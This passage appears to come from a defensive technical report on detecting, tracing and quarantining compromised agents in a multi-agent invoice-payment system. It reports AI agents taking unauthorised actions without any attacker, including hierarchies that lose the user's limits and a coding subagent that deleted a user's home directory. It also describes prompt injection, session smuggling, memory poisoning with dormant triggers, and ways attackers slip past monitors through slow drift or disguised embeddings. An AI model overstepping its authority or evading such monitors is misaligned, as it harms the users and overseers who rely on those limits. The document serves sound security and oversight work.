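Vervier is probably right about how the attacker gets control of the agent, but injection doesn't explain the whole problem. An agent under the attacker's control can do much less if the server refuses to contact internal addresses. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses, which work no matter who controls the agent. The five fixes are therefore better evidence of an old, ordinary programming mistake than of a new kind of attack.

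Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, and he treats the five fixes as confirmation. They do show that very different organisations can make it. To know how common it is, one would also need the number of servers he examined without finding it. The MCP specification doesn't help developers much here, since it has no binding security requirements, as Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, points out. (Syed is Mohiuddin, who published this proposal as an Internet-Draft under that name.)

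### What the log should contain

The company needs a record of normal routing before it can notice a change. For the €4,800 invoice, the log might look like this.

| Task | Parent task | Sender | Recipient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | None | Mail intake | Supervisor | Process and pay invoice 1182, up to €4,800 |
| 502 | 501 | Supervisor | Invoice reader | Read one file |
| 503 | 501 | Supervisor | Vendor checker | Read one supplier's record |
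| 504 | 501 | Supervisor | Approver | Read that supplier's purchase orders |
| 505 | 501 | Supervisor | Payer | Pay up to €4,800 |

A task's parent is the task that led to it. Each row also needs a time, the message type (assignment, question or result), the agents' fixed identifiers, and fingerprints of the model version, prompt and routing rules in use. An investigator can use these fields to look for eight traces of a compromise.

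Most toolkits already produce much of this information, but Ben Naim complains that it usually goes to the developers' debugging tools, where the security team never sees it. He works for ARMO, which sells monitoring software, and his article contains no test results. Still, any company can easily check his point about access by asking its security team for yesterday's list of assignments.

### New pairs, and workers that give orders

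**A new sender-recipient pair** is the easiest trace to find. The six agents in the invoice system can form 30 sender-recipient pairs (6 × 5), but task assignments normally use only five, from the supervisor to each worker. If the log shows the invoice reader assigning a task to the payer, that is one of the other 25 pairs. The investigator needs only the sender, the recipient and the date the pair first occurred. This trace is much less useful in a free-form group chat, where nearly all the pairs may occur within a few days.

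The usual innocent cause of a new pair is a new agent, such as a second payer for foreign currencies. It should have a registration record made before the first message by somebody who controls neither agent. Failover, in which a backup takes over from a failed agent, also creates new pairs. The monitoring system should then show that the regular payer had stopped responding. An attacker may have overloaded the regular payer to make the supervisor turn to the backup, so the investigator should also confirm that the backup's identifier and address match the company's own list.

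**A worker that assigns work to its supervisor** reverses the normal direction of delegation. In the log, the vendor checker would appear as the sender, the supervisor as the recipient and "assignment" as the message type. Session smuggling can leave this record, but only if the software distinguishes assignments from questions and results. Otherwise, the investigator has to count the messages between the original request and the final answer.

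Workers also have legitimate reasons to message their supervisor. The invoice reader may need a better scan, and a changed prompt that encourages it to ask may cause many such requests at once. Investigators can distinguish these requests from a compromise by checking what the supervisor did before it got the final answer. Sending a better scan fits the original task, but a supervisor that calls the payer during a vendor check has gone beyond it.

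### The payer without the approver

If task 505 appeared in the log without task 504, the payer would have been called without the approver. You can detect **a skipped step** like this from the parent task, the recipients and the times, because every assignment to the payer should follow a completed assignment to the approver under the same parent.

A model update or a changed prompt can cause this without an attacker. The new model may merge two steps, or treat "the supplier's details are correct" as approval. A retry the next day can look the same, because the supervisor may open a new parent task and leave the approval under the old one.

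The company can answer the question of the retry by checking the approver's signed record. If the record matches the invoice, amount and account, the approver did its job under another task number. If there is no record, the company's one firm rule has failed, and the company should stop the payment before finding out whether a criminal or a bad prompt was responsible.

### Longer chains and more tasks

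An ordinary invoice leads to four assignments, all one step below the original task. **A longer chain** might run from the supervisor to the vendor checker, then to an outside agent, and on to two more. **A sudden fan-out** might be 40 requests to the vendor checker for a single invoice, possibly an attempt to copy the supplier list. The investigator can find both by following the parent numbers to count the steps back to the original task and the tasks under each parent. Ben Naim gives the example of a planning agent that normally needs four to seven rounds and suddenly runs 40.

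A model update is a likely innocent cause here too, because some models split work into smaller parts than others. A month-end batch also creates more tasks, but in proportion to the input. If 40 invoices arrive, there should be about 160 assignments, each for a different invoice or step. A month-end batch wouldn't explain 40 supplier lookups for one invoice.

### Missing parents and wider scope

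In the invoice system, only the mail intake can start a task without a parent. If any other sender starts **a task with no recorded parent**, the cause may be a forged message, a replayed message, or an agent acting without a request. The parent field may be empty or contain a number that appears nowhere else in the log.

More often, an ordinary software fault is the probable cause of a missing parent number. A new agent's developer may have left out the field, or a queue may have dropped it during failover. Other messages handled by the same agent or queue should then lack parent numbers too, and the sender's log should contain the message with the same fingerprint and nonce. If only the payment order lacks a parent number and the supervisor has no record of sending it, a software fault is a poor explanation.

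A delegated task could have **a scope wider than its parent's**, for example if task 505 allowed payments up to €48,000 when its parent, task 501, allowed only €4,800. Software can detect this only if the log records both tasks' scopes in a comparable form. A gateway that narrows scope at each delegation would refuse such a task, but many systems don't have one.

A harmless fault can also widen a task's scope. A changed prompt may lead the supervisor to request more than it needs, or the scope field may be missing, so the software falls back on everything the worker's role allows. A missing field is easy to recognise because the scope will match the role's default exactly. If a changed prompt is suspected, the investigator should find out where the extra item came from. If the supervisor requested the record of a supplier that had appeared only in an incoming invoice, the invoice probably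 caused the request.

A request can also be unusual without exceeding the parent's scope. In a made-up example from Ben Naim, a customer sends a support ticket with a hidden instruction, and one agent asks another for the records of a whole group of customers instead of just one customer's. The second agent reads 2,400 records, all within its permissions. Comparing the request with earlier ones between the same two agents would reveal a change that a check of the second agent's permissions would miss.

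### A changed supervisor

An attacker who can edit the supervisor's prompt or routing rules can affect many decisions with one change. For example, the payer might receive every invoice under €500 without an approval, which would soon look normal in the log. **A changed supervisor or routing rule with no matching deployment** is therefore worth an alert before any unusual task appears. The investigator compares the fingerprints of the supervisor's program, prompt and rules with the company's deployment records, which show who changed what and when.

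The most common harmless explanation is probably that an outside provider updated its model. The company keeps using the same model name while the provider changes the model behind it, so the company has no deployment to record. A version number in the provider's replies, or the provider's change notice, would confirm this. A model update wouldn't explain a changed routing rule, because the company stores the rules on its own systems. An engineer may have edited a rule by hand during an outage, which the company should confirm with the engineer in person or by phone.

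A rule can be malicious even if it has a matching deployment record, because an attacker who has taken over a developer's account can deploy it in the normal way. The record still gives the investigator the account name and the exact change, which are a good place to start.

### Attack or ordinary change?

The most useful additional facts come from records that the suspect agent can't write, such as the deployment log, the directory's registrations and the records of the approver's signing program. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because the text that misled it may also have included instructions on what to say.

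Checking which tasks changed also helps identify the cause. Suppose the company updates the supervisor's model at 9:00 on Tuesday, and by noon six of 200 invoices have reached the payer without an approval. If the six come from different suppliers but all have the same layout, the new model may be misreading that layout. If all six come from the paper supplier, somebody should check that supplier's invoices for hidden text.

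Both explanations can be true at once. The hidden text may have been in the invoices for weeks, with the old model ignoring it and the new one following it. The company can test this in an isolated copy of the system, with a dummy payer that can't send money. It runs one of the six invoices through each model, with and without the suspicious text, and repeats each combination because a model's choice may vary between runs. Hypothetical results could look like this.

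| | Old model skips the approver | New model skips the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Original invoice | 0 of 10 runs | 8 of 10 runs |
| Suspicious text removed | 0 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

In this case, the attack is the text in the invoices, and the model update made the supervisor vulnerable to it. Going back to the old model would stop the supervisor from skipping approvals but would leave the malicious invoices in the system. If the new model still skipped the approver with the text removed, the update alone would be enough to explain the problem.

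The test works less well if the instruction has reached the shared ledger. Every later task may then read it, so the change affects all suppliers at once and looks like a model update. The company should give the isolated copy the ledger as it was at the time of the suspicious task, and run the test with and without the recent entries.

### Compromises that leave the routing unchanged

A compromised invoice reader that changes only the account number leaves none of the eight traces. The supervisor calls the same agents in the same order with the same scope, and the approver really does approve the payment, so the log would be identical to the normal one above. Somebody has to compare the account number with an independent record to find the theft.

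An attack that travels through the shared ledger, for example from the payer to the reporter, doesn't show up in the routing log either. To trace it, the company would need a separate record of which agents wrote and read each entry.

Session smuggling may also leave the list of sender-recipient pairs unchanged. In Unit 42's first demonstration, the financial assistant had a legitimate reason to talk to the research assistant, and only the number and content of the messages were unusual. Attacks that exploit the flaws in the MCP servers are even less visible in the routing log. The invoice reader calls its usual document tool, and the server behind the tool then connects to an internal address. That connection appears in the server's network log, so anyone watching only the agents will miss it.

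A patient attacker can avoid leaving the remaining traces by staying within the usual pattern. If the vendor checker normally looks up 50 suppliers a day, a compromised supervisor could request two extra records each day and copy a list of 500 suppliers in 250 days.

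## How reliably can detectors find a compromised agent?

An investigator can look for suspicious routing by hand after an incident, but a company that wants to notice it earlier needs software that watches every delegation and raises an alert. The supervisor is a poor substitute for such a detector. Mao and colleagues report that in the TrustFork tests, when the supervisor had to consult all four workers, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

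A reliable detector has a high detection rate, which is the share of malicious cases it flags, and a low false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Some detectors compare each handoff with a plan of what the system may do. Others look for abnormal behaviour, which they recognise by learning from examples or by using a language model.

### Checking handoffs against a plan

In conventional software security, a program has control-flow integrity if it can only follow paths allowed by a policy that was set in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Their steps must follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan can include conditions, for example a second approval for invoices over €10,000, but text in an invoice can't add a step.

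*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how ControlValve applies this idea to handoffs in two stages. Before the work starts, a language model uses trusted information to draw a graph of the permitted calls and write a plain-language rule for each connection. While the agents work, conventional code checks every action against the graph. If the action passes, a second language model judges whether its content and context obey the rule for that connection.

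In a graph for the invoice system, an arrow from one agent to another would mean that the second may run right after the first. The arrows would lead from the invoice reader to the vendor checker, then to the approver, and then to the payer. If a compromised supervisor called the payer straight after the vendor checker, the code would find no arrow between those two and block the call, however persuasive the supervisor's message was.

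The protection depends on what the first model writes. If its rules are too loose, the gap remains for the whole task. For example, if it added an arrow from the vendor checker to the payer with the rule "only if the supplier's details are correct", it would remove the company's one firm rule before any attack began.

A changed account number gets past the graph check because it doesn't affect the routing. Only the second model could catch it, and only if it has the correct account number to compare it with.

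A fixed graph suits the invoice system, where the steps rarely change. It works much less well for a supervisor that improvises, because the graph will either block useful steps or permit nearly everything. *AgentGuardian* (2026) finds that such controls come closest to the security of conventional software and are easy for people to interpret, but may need more instrumentation, meaning code that records each step and can stop it.

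### SentinelAgent

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph with language models that look for abnormal behaviour. Its monitor reads a live record of which agent called which other agent or tool, and checks it at three levels.

- **Nodes** are the agents and tools. IBM's Granite Guardian model looks for agents that have been talked out of their safety rules and for tool calls that don't fit the request.
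- **Edges** are the messages and tool calls between them. A tool called LlamaFirewall looks for injected instructions.
- **Paths** are sequences of steps. The monitor compares them with a library of attack routes that a language model drafts from the system's description and security experts revise.

If a path matches the library, the monitor repeats the first two checks with a stricter threshold. If the stricter checks find nothing, a person decides. The researchers considered treating every unpredicted path as an attack, but expected too many false alarms. The library avoids some of these false alarms, but it contains only paths that somebody has thought of.

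The researchers tested the monitor on two systems. The first was an email assistant. A stranger asked it by email to forward a malicious link to another address, and it did. The monitor flagged the attack. One warning sign the researchers list is the step from the agent that sorts emails to the agent that answers them, but ordinary automatic replies take the same route. The useful evidence was therefore in the email's text and the recipient's address, and a check of the route alone would have missed the attack.

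The second system was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. A text file contained a claim that it could only be read by running it as a program. The agent that runs code warned that this might be unsafe, the user confirmed, and the program uploaded a settings file to an outside server. The monitor traced the whole chain of events.

These demonstrations use prepared examples, so they give no detection or false alarm rate. He, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitor is partly a language model and can make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker's text.

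### Graph neural networks

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on examples of attacks. After each round of conversation, the detector converts each agent's text and each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A graph neural network then repeatedly combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it communicates with and of the messages between them. From the combined numbers, it estimates the probability that the agent is compromised.

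Labels in the training conversations identified the attackers. Some attackers spread wrong answers, some misused tools, and some had false information in their memory. The researchers varied how densely the agents were connected, so that the detector wouldn't depend on one layout.

Companies seldom have labelled examples of attacks on their own agents, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector only on normal conversations.

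1. The detector converts each agent's response into an embedding, x.
2. It combines x with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole system.
3. During training, it makes artificial "compromised" agents by adding noise to some embeddings: x′ = x + α‖x‖u. Here u is a random direction, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and α sets how strong the noise is.
4. It learns to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far away.
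5. In use, it measures how similar each agent is to all the agents, on average. The lower the similarity, the higher the agent's risk score.

The same researchers compared the two detectors on systems connected as chains, trees, stars and random networks. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random compromised agent a higher risk score than a random healthy one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

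| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 99–100% | 75–86% |
| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 98–99% | 60–76% |
| Tool attack | 98–100% | 80–94% |
| False memories | 99–100% | 77–89% |
| False memories, after G-Safeguard had trained only on prompt injection | 60–64% | 73–79% |

G-Safeguard is nearly perfect on the kinds of attack it was trained on but not much better than guessing on the new one. BlindGuard does better on the new attack, but would still rank a healthy agent as more suspicious than a compromised one in more than a fifth of comparisons. The last row covers only one switch between attacks, so other combinations may give different results.

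The comparison doesn't measure false alarms in a healthy system. Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in every test and had each detector flag the three agents with the highest scores. In a system with no compromised agents, that rule would flag three healthy ones, or half the agents in the invoice system. A company would need to set a score threshold instead, and the AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold would cause. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only simulated systems.

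BlindGuard treats an agent as suspicious if its messages differ from those of the other agents. That makes sense when all the agents discuss the same question, but in the invoice system, the payer writes bank transfers and the reporter writes summaries even when neither is compromised. The agent with the most unusual job might therefore get the highest suspicion score.

### Attention-based trust scores

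He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, examine a language model's attention weights as it processes a message. These weights determine how much each word affects the model's processing of the text. They belong to separate units called heads, and each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model used here, has 32 heads. Their method, A-Trust, averages each head's weights across the layers to get 32 numbers per message.

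Six simple classifiers use these numbers to estimate whether the message has false facts, bad logic, irrelevant content, bias, unclear wording or poor writing. If any estimate exceeds its threshold, the system discards the message. When the factual estimate is borderline, a Gemini model with access to Google Search checks the claim. A-Trust can use its own copy of Llama, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the agents' models.

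The researchers trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 faulty and sound messages, many of which GPT-4o had written. They then ran four attacks, including the Agent-in-the-Middle attack described earlier, on chains, trees and complete networks of agents. The tasks were physics, mathematics, programming and general questions. A-Trust detected 77.1% to 90.4% of the malicious messages. The classifiers hadn't trained on these attacks, so this result is better evidence of performance on unfamiliar attacks than G-Safeguard's scores in the first four rows above.

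A-Trust also flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages when there was no attack. This range probably understates its false alarm rate, because it covers only messages from tasks that the agents solved correctly. With A-Trust running, the agents got 31% to 51% of the attack-free tasks wrong, and the confused messages in those tasks are the most likely to look untrustworthy.

He, Dai and colleagues also tried removing any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the latest 20 queries. This removed every malicious agent and no healthy ones, but the malicious agents in the test misbehaved persistently. If a compromised invoice reader falsified only one invoice in 20, A-Trust would flag about 12% of its messages, compared with 8% for a healthy agent, assuming a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 8%.

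A detector might miss even the one false message. "The supplier's account is DE89…, verified today" is clear, relevant and well written. Only the account number is wrong, and a web search is unlikely to reveal a paper supplier's bank account.

### What happened when others tested the detectors

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) rebuilt G-Safeguard and BlindGuard for a recommendation system whose agents represent either users or products. G-Safeguard's original tests used agents that all had the same role. The researchers had to replace part of BlindGuard because user agents and product agents have very different numbers of connections. The adapted version moderately reduced the attack's spread among user agents in most settings. This setup is a fairer test for systems with specialised agents, and the result is weaker than the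 original scores suggest.

*INFA-Guard* (2026) tested G-Safeguard for comparison and found that it still reduced the success of injection, tool and memory attacks, but the original study had tested the same kinds of attack.

An attacker who knows about the detector could also rewrite the malicious text until its embedding looks like that of an ordinary message, while keeping the false account number. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) warns that unusual embeddings can become an unreliable sign once attackers adapt.

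Good test results aren't always due to the detector. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tested agents built on five models and found that some attacks failed even without the added defence, because the model provider's filter blocked them or the model refused. A company that switches to another model could lose that protection without changing its detector. ChannelGuard's own defence stopped every tool-poisoning attack in the tests, but reworded attacks got past it.

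### How many alerts are real?

A detector that performs well in a laboratory can still be nearly useless in practice, because malicious delegations are rare. If a company makes 100,000 delegations a day, of which 10 are malicious, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would catch nine or ten malicious delegations a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
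- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%

At five minutes per alert, the security team would need 84 hours a day to read them all. Even if the detector caught all 10 malicious delegations, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to about 1%.

For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise at most 9.5 false alarms among 99,990 harmless delegations, or about one in 10,500. A-Trust's lowest false alarm rate, 6.7%, is roughly 700 times too high, although that rate is for messages, not delegations. Even if it saw no false alarms in testing, the company would have to check about 31,500 harmless delegations to be 95% confident that the detector's false alarm rate is below one in 10,500.

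Checking handoffs against a fixed graph may produce almost no false alarms in a stable workflow, because every legitimate handoff in the graph passes. False alarms come in bursts when the company adds an agent or changes the order of the steps without updating the graph.

### Requiring two signals

The company can also raise an alert only when two detectors agree. Suppose each detector catches 95% of malicious delegations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Both flag a malicious delegation with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and a harmless one with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The company then gets about 9 real alerts and 10 false ones a day, so nearly half are real, but it misses about one malicious delegation in 10 instead of one in 20.

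In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. If both are language models reading the same message, both may flag an unusual but genuine invoice. The table shows how the result changes with the probability that the second detector repeats the first one's false alarm. For simplicity, the number of real alerts stays at 9 in the first three rows.

| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
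|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 47% |
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 30% | 300 | 3% |
| 100% (the same detector twice) | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Even a 10% overlap removes most of the benefit. The company should therefore combine signals from different records, such as an unusual message and an account number that doesn't match the payment history. These signals can still be wrong at the same time, for example when a supplier really changes banks and writes an unusual message to announce it.

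### Unauthorised actions without an attacker

The calculation so far assumes that only attackers make agents exceed their authority. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without an attacker. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task requires some preparation, and certain actions must wait for the user's approval.

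One of the tasks resembles the invoice system. The agents have to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but mustn't issue any payment before the user approves. They have the tools both to prepare the batch and to issue the payments. None of the texts contains a malicious instruction, so the only pressure to overstep is the agents' tendency to finish the job.

The researchers ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of equal agents, and with hierarchies of one to three levels of supervisors. The table gives averages over five models. Fixed rules, not another language model, determined whether a reserved action had taken effect.

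| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85% |
| Equal agents | 0.7% | 86% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 94% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 99% |

In a hierarchy, a supervisor rewrites the user's request for each worker, and a limit in the request can be lost. A language model that reviewed the records traced more than 70% of these losses to the first handoff. Adding levels to the hierarchy didn't make the losses more frequent, but it made an agent with the right tools more likely to act without having received the limit. Adding agents at the same level hardly changed how often this happened, so the number of agents doesn't explain the increase. But the deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, and the experiment can't separate their effects from the effect of depth.

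When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did every job, the hierarchies took unauthorised actions in 1.0% of tasks, compared with 24.9% when Sol supervised workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Sol lost the user's limit about as often in both cases, but when it was the worker, it usually did not take the reserved action. Smaller models cost less, which gives companies a reason to choose the mixed arrangement.

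Xu and colleagues also cite a case outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and one of its subagents deleted most of the user's home directory. A detector would have been right to raise an alert, even though no attacker was involved.

Suppose the invoice system handles 1,000 tasks a day and takes unauthorised actions in 2.7% of them, the rate for one level of supervisors. That is 27 tasks a day without any attack. If a real attack adds one more, a detector that perfectly identifies unauthorised actions will flag 28 tasks, only one of which is malicious. The rate of unauthorised actions in practice could be much lower, because the benchmark deliberately puts the reserved tools within reach.

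The company should block all 28 actions, but it needs evidence of outside influence, such as hidden text in an invoice or a changed prompt, before treating one as an attack. The tests of the graph detectors reveal little about whether they can distinguish attacks from harmless failures, such as an agent relying on outdated data. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the tests focus on agents that the researchers had made malicious rather than on such failures.

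Xu and colleagues also tested a way to recognise unauthorised actions. A separate model receives only the user's original request and the list of tools, and classifies each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval or not allowed. A monitor then checks every tool call against these classifications, regardless of what the supervisors have written since. The classifications were 97.7% to 99.2% accurate, with reserved and required work given equal weight. The monitor reduced unauthorised actions with every combination of models and blocked at most 3.5% of the calls that the tasks required.

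The alternative was to pass permissions down the chain and let each agent narrow them. This stopped all the unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of required calls because supervisors couldn't predict what later workers would need. Muruaga's gateway also narrows permissions at each handoff, but it calculates them from fixed roles rather than letting the delegating agent choose.

### Slow drift

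A detector that learns what is normal has to keep learning, because suppliers, models and workloads change. An attacker can use this continued learning to change what the detector classifies as normal.

Suppose the vendor checker looks up 50 suppliers a day, and a detector raises an alert when the daily total is more than 20% above the average of the previous 30 days. A compromised supervisor increases the lookups by 1% a day. Each daily total is about 16% above the 30-day average, so the detector never raises an alert. After 100 days, the vendor checker is looking up 135 suppliers a day.

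The company can catch this by keeping a fixed baseline from a period it has investigated and comparing new data with both averages. It can also compare the number of lookups with the number of invoices. If the invoices haven't increased, the system is now making 2.7 times as many lookups per invoice as before. A fixed baseline will eventually raise false alarms about real changes in the business, so somebody has to approve each update to it.

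Slow drift doesn't require an attacker either. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose steps each look reasonable but together go beyond what the user authorised. An agent may read related records the task doesn't need, use a tool outside its permitted set, affect people who aren't part of the task, or keep data after the task ends. A detector has to compare the whole series of steps with the original permission, because each step may look almost the same as the last.

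### Dormant compromises

A compromised agent may also do nothing unusual for weeks. For example, an attacker could plant an entry in the vendor checker's memory that takes effect only when an invoice exceeds €100,000. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack that used ordinary queries to plant false memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

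Until the large invoice arrives, a detector that looks for abnormal behaviour will correctly find none. If the company records its baseline of normal behaviour during those weeks, the baseline will include the compromised agent's behaviour.

Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026, including 13 on benchmarks and evaluation. One person classified all the papers, so some classifications may be debatable. None of the benchmarks tests attacks that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger. The detection rates above come from attacks that were active during the test, so they can't be used to estimate how often detectors find dormant ones.

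The company could replay old invoices in an isolated copy of the system and look for different behaviour, but it doesn't know which trigger to include. If one invoice in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it. The company can check stored memory for entries that no approved task wrote without knowing the trigger, so this check can find the false entry before the agent uses it. A plan of permitted handoffs also works without a baseline. If the dormant vendor checker tried to call the payer, the plan would block the first attempt.

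## When one agent is quarantined, which others are affected?

At 10:15 a detector flags the vendor checker, and the company quarantines it, cutting it off from messages, tools and credentials but keeping its state for investigation. The vendor checker can't send anything new, but other agents have already read its results, an outside agent still has a token the vendor checker passed to it, and the supervisor has no other agent to check suppliers.

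"Affected" can therefore mean three different things, and responders need a separate list for each.

- Tainted agents have used the vendor checker's output, either directly or through another agent. Anything they have written or done since then may be wrong.
- Holders of passed-on authority have a token, a permission or an open task that came from the vendor checker. They can still act on it, even if they have never read its results.
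- Blocked agents can't do their job without the vendor checker, although their past work may be perfectly sound.

Each list calls for different work. Somebody has to check what the tainted agents did, cancel the passed-on authority, and find another source for the blocked agents. A company that combines the lists will probably stop some healthy agents. It may also restart a tainted approver as soon as a replacement vendor checker is running, because the approver seemed to be only waiting for one.

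The authority list is the easiest to forget. Suppose that at 09:40 the vendor checker gave an outside bank-verification agent a token for the supplier database, valid until 11:40. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that stopping a task may not invalidate a token that another service already has, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Responders also have to look for any tokens the outside agent exchanged this one for. The token belongs on the list even if the attacker arrived after 09:40, since the vendor checker may have kept a copy.

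### OpenAI's three measures

The lists don't show how serious the damage could be. OpenAI suggests three measures for that.

An agent's reachable surface covers the data and systems it can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send information. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible despite the company's controls. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before another person or system has to make an independent decision.

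OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent can't send a harmful one on its own. But by then it has read the customers' records, and it may be able to disclose them through another permitted route.

The vendor checker's maximum completed effect depends on whether the approver's decision is independent. The vendor checker can copy every supplier's bank details on its own, because nobody else has to agree before it queries the database. It can't pay anyone until the approver decides, but the approver bases its decision on the vendor checker's result. If the approver has no other source for the account number, its decision isn't independent, and the vendor checker's maximum completed effect includes a €4,800 transfer to the attacker.

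OpenAI gives no formula for any of the measures, so two teams could rate the same agent differently. Muruaga's gateway does quantify what an agent can reach, but this number is a limit set in advance and doesn't show which agents have used a bad result. After an incident, OpenAI recommends judging severity by the effective blast radius and the completed effects, including what changed, what is still active, and whether other deployments may be exposed. To determine this, responders have to trace the vendor checker's output.

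### Tracing forward and backward

Responders can trace the output through a provenance graph, which records the agent that produced each piece of data and the agents that later used it. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the earliest plausible time at which the attacker could have gained influence over the vendor checker, and mark it as tainted from then on.
2. Sort all later reads, writes and messages by time.
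3. Go through them in order. Whenever an agent uses a source that is already tainted, mark that agent as tainted from that moment. Do the same for files and ledger entries that a tainted agent writes.
4. At the end of the log, list every tainted agent with the time at which it became tainted.
5. Trace backward from the vendor checker to find the origin. List what it had read before it first misbehaved, then where each of those inputs came from.
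6. If the origin turns out to be earlier or somewhere else, start again from there.

The last step matters because the vendor checker may not be the only agent affected. If it picked up a false instruction from a supplier file, another department's agent may have read the same file. A forward trace from the vendor checker would miss that agent, which never used the checker's output, but a forward trace from the file would find both.

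*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) introduced BackTracker, a tool for tracing attacks backward on ordinary operating systems. BackTracker starts from a sign of trouble, such as a suspicious file, finds the files and processes that could have affected it, and displays the chains of events as a graph. King and Chen tested it on real attacks against honeypots, which are computers set up for intruders to attack. In each case, it highlighted how the intruder got in.

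*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tests backward tracing between AI agents as part of a system for containing faults. The software starts from a bad result and ranks the earlier steps that could have caused it. In simulations, it ranked the true source first in 37% of cases and in the top three in 97%, so it is better at narrowing the source to a few candidates than at identifying it.

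In each of the 36 runs on real machines, the software had a single bad result and no good ones to compare it with. It always ranked the step that produced the bad result first and the true origin second. But the evidence against the origin was no stronger than the evidence against the steps before it, and the origin ranked higher only because it was closer to the bad result. In nine runs, the origin was a faulty plan that had also reached other branches of the work, and containment that began from the top-ranked step missed those branches every time.

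Correct results can help show which of several suspected agents is at fault. If the payer sends money to the wrong account, the fault may lie with the payer, the approver, the vendor checker or the invoice reader. If the same payer and approver handled ten correct payments that morning using account numbers from another source, the investigator should look at the vendor checker first.

### The time rule

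A forward trace that ignores time will include agents that used the vendor checker's output while it was still reliable. Zhan and colleagues avoid this with a simple rule. An agent is tainted if it is an origin of the fault, or if it used a source after that source became tainted. For a source u and a user v, the condition is:

time u became tainted ≤ time v used u

In the following example, the workers read each other's results directly, and the approver sends its decision straight to the payer. The approver's entry at 10:06 is the only new ledger entry.

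| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The invoice reader uses the vendor checker's list of supplier names |
| 10:00 | An attacker takes control of the vendor checker |
| 10:02 | The reporter reads the ledger for the last time |
| 10:05 | The approver uses the vendor checker's result for invoice 1182 |
| 10:06 | The approver writes its decision to the ledger |
| 10:10 | The approver instructs the payer to pay €4,800 |
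| 10:15 | The company quarantines the vendor checker |

If you draw an arrow for each use and ignore the times, the arrows lead from the vendor checker to four agents: the invoice reader, the approver, the payer and, through the ledger, the reporter. Only two of these agents remain when you apply the time rule.

| Agent | Source it used | Source tainted from | Time of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
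| Invoice reader | Vendor checker | 10:00 | 09:50 | Clean |
| Approver | Vendor checker | 10:00 | 10:05 | Tainted from 10:05 |
| Payer | Approver | 10:05 | 10:10 | Tainted from 10:10 |
| Reporter | Approver's ledger entry | 10:06 | 10:02 | Clean |

The reporter is clean for now, but it will become tainted if it reads the ledger in the evening and the approver's entry is still there. Until responders have dealt with that entry, they have to keep the trace running or keep the reporter from reading it.

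The rule also works better on versions of data than on whole agents. If the approver's 10:05 read had fetched a result that the vendor checker saved at 09:55, a trace that records only agents would mark the approver as tainted, because the attacker controlled the vendor checker by 10:05. But the saved result would be older than the attack and, if nobody had changed it, still sound. Zhan and colleagues' system identifies each version by a fingerprint of its content, so it can tell the 09:55 version from a later one.

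### When the supervisor reads the result

So far, the supervisor hasn't read anything the vendor checker wrote after 10:00. Suppose it reads the result at 10:04 to decide what to do next. The result stays in the text its model works from, so it could influence every later decision in the session.

| Time | The supervisor's assignment | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58 | Vendor checker: check the paper supplier | No |
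| 10:03 | Approver: compare invoice 1182 with the purchase orders | No |
| 10:07 | Invoice reader: read invoice 1183 | Yes |
| 10:09 | Payer: prepare a transfer for invoice 1182 | Yes |
| 10:12 | Reporter: add invoice 1182 to tonight's summary | Yes |

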